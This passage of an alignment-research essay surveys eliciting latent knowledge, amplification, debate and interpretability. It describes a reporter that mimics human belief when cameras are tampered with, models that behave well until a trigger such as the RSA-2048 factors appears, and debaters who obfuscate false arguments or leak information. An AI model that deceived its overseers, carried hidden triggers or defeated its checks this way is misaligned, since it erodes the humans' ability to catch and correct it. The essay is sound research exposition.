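This wrong bridge became the central difficulty in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a 2021 Alignment Research Center (ARC) report in which Christiano and colleagues restated the problem of camera tampering. In their example, an AI operates a vault to protect a diamond, and a predictor forecasts what the vault's camera will show. Developers add a reporter, which uses the predictor's internal computations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train the reporter on cases simple enough for people to know the answer.

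The developers want a direct translator, which converts the predictor's information into human terms. They might instead get a human simulator, which predicts what a person would believe after watching the video. Both give the same answers in training as long as the people labeling the cases make no mistakes. If the labelers do make mistakes, the simulator scores higher because it reproduces those mistakes. When a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake, the translator reports the theft, while the simulator reports that the diamond is safe.

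People could label harder cases if they were better informed, so Christiano and colleagues consider giving them AI assistants trained through iterated amplification or similar methods. They argue that even if the assistants work as intended, gradient descent, the standard way to train neural networks, may discover things that assisted human science could learn only with much more computation. For example, training a network to predict how proteins fold may take far less computation than training one that can also explain why they fold that way. If so, an overseer only slightly more powerful than the model would not be universal. People could instead adopt the best predictive model directly, as in "Learning the prior", but that model might have no variable that corresponds to "diamond".

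A preference for simple reporters may favor the simulator over the translator if the predictor grows large enough. The simulator has to contain a person's entire picture of the world, which has a fixed size. The translator only has to locate a few human concepts in the predictor, but this may become more complicated as the predictor grows, for instance if the translator has to get from people to molecules, then to atoms, then to quantum fields. This possibility is a serious problem for the 2019 hope that the right bridge would also be the simplest explanation.

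Another proposal penalizes a reporter for relying on results that the predictor computes late. The translator can answer once the predictor has computed that the thief takes the diamond, while the simulator seems to need the finished video. A counterexample is a thief who first rigs the camera and will steal the diamond only if nobody can notice. As soon as the camera is rigged, the simulator can predict that people will believe the diamond is safe, even though the predictor has not yet computed whether the thief will take it.

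Christiano and colleagues also suggest penalizing computation, since the translator can reuse reasoning the predictor has already done. They could not rule out that a clever choice of training questions would make this work. Their counterexamples show that a method could fail, but they don't show that ordinary training would usually produce a human simulator. They judge methods by whether they could fail because they want one that keeps working however capable AI becomes.

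An honest reporter would only have to distinguish the normal reason that Alice looks well, that she is living her normal life, from unusual ones, such as an actor taking her place. It would not have to define "well" in terms of atoms. Christiano and colleagues sketch how to build a utility function from the reporter's answers. You use them to judge only what happens to you over the next 24 hours and to choose whom to trust with later decisions, usually a slightly older version of yourself. That person does the same, and so on, until someone in the chain understands enough to judge the distant future.

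### ARC's work in 2025 and 2026

ARC later looked for a way to tell whether a prediction comes about for the usual reason. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* aims to distinguish cases where the model predicts that the diamond will stay in the vault from cases where it predicts that someone will tamper with the cameras. Mechanistic anomaly detection would explain why the model normally predicts an image of the diamond, then flag any case where the same prediction has a different cause. The detector would not need a complete translation of the model's knowledge into human concepts.

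*Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models* (Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose, 2025) reports early tests of simpler detectors, which worked well on some tasks, but none worked across all the models and tasks tried. *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a 2026 overview by one ARC researcher, describes the idea as "mostly on the back burner" at ARC and adds that nobody has managed to turn it into a well-defined mathematical conjecture.

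ARC has turned to the more basic problem of explaining what networks do. *Competing with sampling*, which describes ARC's work in 2025, sets the goal of estimating a network's average output from its structure at least as accurately as running it on random inputs for the same amount of time would. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe only when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. Estimating the catastrophe's probability by sampling would take about 10¹⁸ runs. Someone who understood the network's structure could estimate each condition's probability separately, using about 3 million runs in total, and multiply the results.

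These explanations may be as large as the network and just as unreadable to people, so an algorithm would have to use them. ARC hopes to build each explanation alongside the network during training, using a similar amount of compute. By the end of 2025, it had a method that appeared to work for networks with random weights, and partial results for a two-layer network in which only the second layer was trained.

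Christiano returned to ARC as executive director in 2026. In *Returning to ARC*, he bets that explaining a phenomenon is not much harder than finding it, which extends his 2019 hope about the overhead of bridging hypotheses. He thinks the bet has a less than even chance of being right, and gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. In a reply to a comment there, he said that ARC cannot yet fully explain even the simplest networks.

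Former ARC researcher David Matolcsi is more skeptical. The discussion of his 2025 series, *Obstacles in ARC's agenda*, raises the problem that an explanation has limited space. It must reliably cover any scheming by the model, even scheming that doesn't affect training performance, while leaving out the many other details that don't affect it either. In 2026, a commenter who had returned to ARC replied that ARC now had much clearer answers to most of the questions about its agenda, though perhaps not more comforting ones.

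Even a complete explanation would leave open what the agent should aim for. The 2026 overview calls this question the most neglected part of ARC's agenda and says ARC has recently spent very little time on it. Its author wants an AI that makes the world better by the user's eventual judgment, not one that influences the user into judging the world favorably, and considers telling these apart a real technical problem.

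### Separating facts from statements during training

LawZero, an AI safety organization, is trying to build the distinction between truth and human belief into a model from the start. In *The Scientist AI*, Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting the training data so that each claim comes with its source. For example, the false claim "The Sun revolves around the Earth" would become the true statement "Ptolemy wrote that the Sun revolves around the Earth." The model learns from the attributed statement and has to infer whether the original claim is correct. A large amount of text saying that the Earth is flat would then teach the model about the people who wrote it, without necessarily changing what it infers about the Earth's shape.

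In this design, a generator proposes hypotheses and explanations, and an estimator assigns probabilities to them. Only the estimator has to be neutral, because it checks what the generator produces. To keep it neutral, its training must not depend on whether its predictions led to good or bad outcomes. Otherwise it could learn to choose predictions for their effects, including self-fulfilling ones. Fornasiere and colleagues would have the estimator predict how likely an event is if the estimator gives a particular answer, and they acknowledge that making such estimates accurate is an open problem.

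Users would query the system in "fact mode", the form that the training data reserves for established facts. In the vault example, they would ask whether the diamond is in the room, not whether a guard would say it is. A human simulator answers the question about the guard, so training a model to distinguish the two questions addresses the problem more directly than adding a reporter afterward.

But the model still has to learn what "fact" means from examples, and people can supply only facts they could establish. "True" and "what people would establish as true" fit those examples equally well. Fornasiere and colleagues expect that reusing words across many contexts will fix their meanings, and they want the generator to state its causal reasoning in a form people can inspect. Both could make a wrong interpretation easier to notice, but neither provides examples from cases people cannot check.

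## What the argument requires of iterated amplification

Both remedies for malicious world models, the filter and the better prior, rely on the unproven assumption that amplification produces a universal overseer. The hope that HCH can translate a simulation of atoms into facts about people relies on it too. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano writes that the alignment of iterated amplification largely depends on whether HCH is universal, and he leaves that question open.

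### Perfect optimization and real training

Christiano divides the question in two. In the idealized version, the question is whether the overseer would be universal if all its searches were perfect. This overseer gets more resources when the computation C is more complex, but it doesn't look at C. One of his candidates uses HCH to score every possible piece of advice by how much it would help with a question, and then to answer the question using the highest-scoring advice.

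Perfect search makes the overseer's job much easier. For example, if an agent copied its story from an obscure book, the best advice identifies the book, and HCH only has to compare the two texts to see that the story isn't original. This is why Christiano hopes that an idealized overseer needs only a fixed multiple of the budget of the computation it dominates.

A real overseer cannot search every book, so the practical version lets it use C as a hint. It might read a transcript of the agent's computation, share weights and internal activity with the agent while both train, or look up individual training examples. It could then notice which book the agent drew on. Christiano doesn't expect the practical version to be universal unless the idealized one is. He also thinks none of his practical proposals is plausibly universal "without some additional mechanisms", so even a proof about HCH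 would not be enough.

Christiano worries much less about agents that invent their own ways of reasoning than about methods that work for no reason anyone can state, like the unlabeled table that forecasts the stock market. Suppose a process f designs a new method g and uses it with hardly any testing. Outsiders trust g only because they trust f. An overseer that dominates f knows why f expects g to work, and it can use those reasons when it tries to dominate g.

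### Malicious optimization inside HCH

HCH could contain the same kind of malicious optimization that it is supposed to detect, even if everyone in the tree means well. In a tree of 10¹⁰⁰ people, ideas that get people to pass them on will spread. This selection could be much stronger than the evolution that produced humans, and it might favor sets of instructions that, when followed, advance an aim none of the people share.

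Christiano's response is a pair of procedures that call each other. Filtered-HCH answers questions as HCH does, but before it returns an answer, it sends a record of the whole computation to Filter. Filter asks Filtered-HCH for the best argument that something is wrong with the record, then asks whether the record is problematic in light of that argument. If so, Filtered-HCH returns an error symbol instead of the answer. The people checking the record treat what came from lower in the tree as a possible attack, even though the people who produced the answer trusted it.

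Filter repeats the check three times and takes a majority vote, which is possible because the question is yes or no. Suppose an HCH computation turns malicious with probability 10⁻⁶, whatever the question, and a check needs ten times that computation's budget. If the risk grows in proportion to the budget, each check fails with probability 10⁻⁵. If the failures are independent, the chance that at least two of the three checks fail is about 3 × (10⁻⁵)² = 3 × 10⁻¹⁰.

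The calculation does not hold if particular inputs trigger failure. Suppose the record contains a passage that subverts each check with probability 0.9. At least two of the three checks then fail with probability 0.97, so voting makes the result worse. Christiano hopes that because a malicious computation runs on top of well-meaning people, only a small part of it can be malicious. A version of Filtered-HCH too small to run the attack might detect that part. If the attacker knows why its attack would work, a universal Filtered-HCH knows too. But this defense assumes universality, so it cannot be evidence that HCH is universal.

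### Inputs that never come up in training

The planner relies on a learned policy and value function, and amplification trains a new model in every round. Any of these models could behave well during training and badly afterward. Christiano's example is a model that behaves well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that is the product of two large primes. If nobody can factor the number during training, the model passes every test. After training, such a policy could stop suggesting safe plans, and such a value function could overrate dangerous ones.

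Universality doesn't remove this danger, because the agent may never have considered what it would do if it saw the factors.

Developers could instead use adversarial training, in which a second system searches for inputs that make the model behave unacceptably, and training penalizes that behavior. In the RSA-2048 case, however, the adversary could understand the trigger perfectly and still be unable to produce it. Christiano would therefore let the adversary propose a pseudo-input, which describes a situation without supplying all its details. "The agent sees the factors of RSA-2048" is enough, as long as someone can estimate how the model would behave in that situation.

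The difficulty is deciding which descriptions to allow. No model could behave acceptably in a situation described as "the agent kills everyone". Other descriptions might not match any possible input. For example, a model could be triggered by a file whose SHA-512 hash, a 512-bit fingerprint, is all zeros. Such a file almost certainly exists, but the adversary may have no way to prove it. A model's trigger could also be disguised, because determining whether two circuits compute the same function can take an enormous amount of computation. Christiano considers worst-case behavior one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI built with familiar methods could be impossible.

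### The process that trains the agent

The stored table of harmful responses in *Nuances with ascription universality* raises a related problem, because the table involves no reasoning for an overseer to match. Christiano agreed in a reply to Evan Hubinger, the essay's author, that the table is easy to dominate. He said that the overseer should have to dominate the training process that produced it, and that this can be hard.

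This matters for amplification because each round trains a model to imitate a more capable team, and Hubinger suggests that this step could realistically produce something like the table. Christiano's practical proposals account for this possibility by letting C be an entire training run, with the overseer sharing the network's weights and activity throughout. But the overseer then has much more to match, because a training run is a far larger computation than a single use of the finished model.

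Hubinger also defines universality differently. Under his definition, a system is universal if its stated beliefs are as informative as any other beliefs someone could ascribe to that same system. Christiano thought this was probably the better approach in the long run, though harder to use in his arguments about oversight.

### The cost of the overseer

For the agent to keep up with the 2018 benchmark, the overseer has to recognize good plans whenever the agent can. It also can't use too much compute. If running the overseer takes ten times as much compute as running the agent's policy, scoring every action makes training take about eleven times as much. Scoring one action in a hundred adds only 10%, and Christiano hopes that agents can learn from such infrequent scores.

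A commenter objected that the agent would still have to predict the overseer's judgment while choosing what to do. Suppose a simple reward function lets the agent compare 10,000 plans in a given time. If an accurate model of the overseer takes ten times as long to run, the agent can compare only 1,000. It could use a faster, cruder model, but might then choose worse plans. Christiano had pointed out that a tenfold slowdown may be a smaller loss than giving up reinforcement learning. But the slower agent would still be at a disadvantage if a competitor could use reinforcement learning without the slowdown.

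The problem also affects the model-based design, because the planner applies its utility function to every future it samples. Amplification therefore has to produce a utility function that takes little compute to run but still captures what the compute-intensive overseer knows.

### Obfuscated arguments

Some of the best evidence about these requirements comes from debate, a method in which two AI systems argue about a question and a human judge decides who wins. Like amplification, debate breaks a hard question into steps that people can judge. In *Debate update* (2020), Barnes and Christiano described tests in which people debated physics problems in front of human judges. They had hoped that debaters could lead a judge to the decisive step of an argument of any length. But they found that a dishonest debater could often build an argument that both debaters knew was wrong, though neither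 could find the error.

They give a recipe for doing this in formal logic. To defend a false claim F, a debater chooses a claim A that has a 50% chance of being true, then asserts both "A" and "if A, then F". Exactly one of these is false, but the opponent doesn't know which. The debater can then defend each claim in the same way. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, only one of which is false, and a judge who checks 100 at random has less than a 10% chance of finding it.

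A judge could not reject every argument of this kind, because honest arguments can be just as long and fragile. Some honest arguments in the tests had about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written out. Judges often had to be at least 99% confident about a single step to favor the honest side, and Barnes and Christiano thought this was probably unreasonable to expect.

In amplification, the equivalent is a team that splits a question into subquestions its model cannot answer. A reply in the comments explains that you sometimes have to unpack the entire tree of subquestions to distinguish it from one that reaches the right answer.

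HCH could still work in its ideal form, since a large enough tree could check every claim. But a real overseer, only slightly more powerful than the agent, may not be able to learn everything the agent knows. Earlier proofs had shown that debate could settle problems in PSPACE and then NEXP, two classes that include problems whose arguments may be exponentially long. But those proofs applied only to debaters with unlimited computing power. Barnes and Christiano concluded that with realistic debaters, a judge can trust only claims in a much smaller class, MA. These are roughly the claims for which a debater could write out a complete proof short enough to check.

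The tests were informal, and the researchers had not systematically checked whether other experts could find the errors. They also noted that experts know many things from experience that they can't turn into a short argument for a layperson. They hoped that methods like "Learning the prior" might help with such knowledge.

### Prover-estimator debate

A later version of debate does not require anyone to find the false step. In *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025), one AI, the prover, splits a claim into subclaims, and another, the estimator, assigns each a probability. The prover then chooses a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low. It gains points if the next round reveals an error in that direction and loses points if the error is in the other direction. Human judgment decides the last round.

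Suppose an argument has ten subclaims, exactly one is false, and neither side knows which. The estimator gives each a 90% chance of being true but maintains that one of them is false. The prover picks a subclaim and says that 90% is too low. If a human could check that subclaim immediately, the prover would gain 0.1 with probability 0.9 and lose 0.9 with probability 0.1, for an expected gain of zero. The estimator can therefore reject the argument without knowing where the error is.

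Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that for any prover, an estimator with comparable computation can limit the prover's average reward for wrong answers. They also prove that an honest prover can reliably earn a reward if it can answer all the subclaims and its argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if changing each subclaim's answer with probability at most ε changes the conclusion with probability at most ρε. If two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the claim that most studies find this has ρ = 4. A conclusion that needs all 100 of its steps to be true has ρ = 100, so a 1% doubt about each step could be enough to overturn it, and the method may reject such an argument even when it is correct. A version dated July 2026 corrects the definition of stability, because the earlier definition had caused an error in the main theorem.

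The theorem shows that obfuscation need not defeat an overseer with limited computing power, but it does not establish universality. It requires a prover that can break its reasoning into subclaims that it can resolve and people can judge. A network may have learned things that it cannot express this way, which is why Christiano needed bridging hypotheses. The guarantee also holds only on average over questions, so a malicious model that waits for the right moment could succeed with a single false prediction.

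The proof doesn't explain how to train the estimator. It constructs one through a procedure that needs the correct answers at every step, so nobody could run it on a problem that is too hard to solve. Training would have to find a suitable estimator some other way, and the training signal gets weaker as the debate gets deeper. With ρ = 4 and five levels, it could take on the order of a thousand debates to get a useful signal.

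*When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) points out that a debater can follow the rules and argue honestly while also using the transcript to disclose information it shouldn't. An overseer could therefore reach the right answer through debate and still not know everything the debaters were doing.

### Reading the agent's internal activity

The practical version of universality requires the overseer to learn from the agent's computation itself. Researchers have begun to build tools that could help. In December 2025, Anthropic presented activation oracles, language models trained to answer plain-language questions about their own internal activity. By May 2026, it had also published *Natural Language Autoencoders*, on turning the internal activity of its Claude models into text.

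These tools resemble the reporter in the vault example, so they too might report what people would believe anyway instead of the information in the model.

In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda describes his team's move toward work they can test on safety problems in current models. A method can pass such tests and still miss some of what a model knows. That may be acceptable in a tool that monitors a model, but it is a bigger problem for Christiano's overseer, because the planner chooses actions using scores that leave out any harm the overseer misses.
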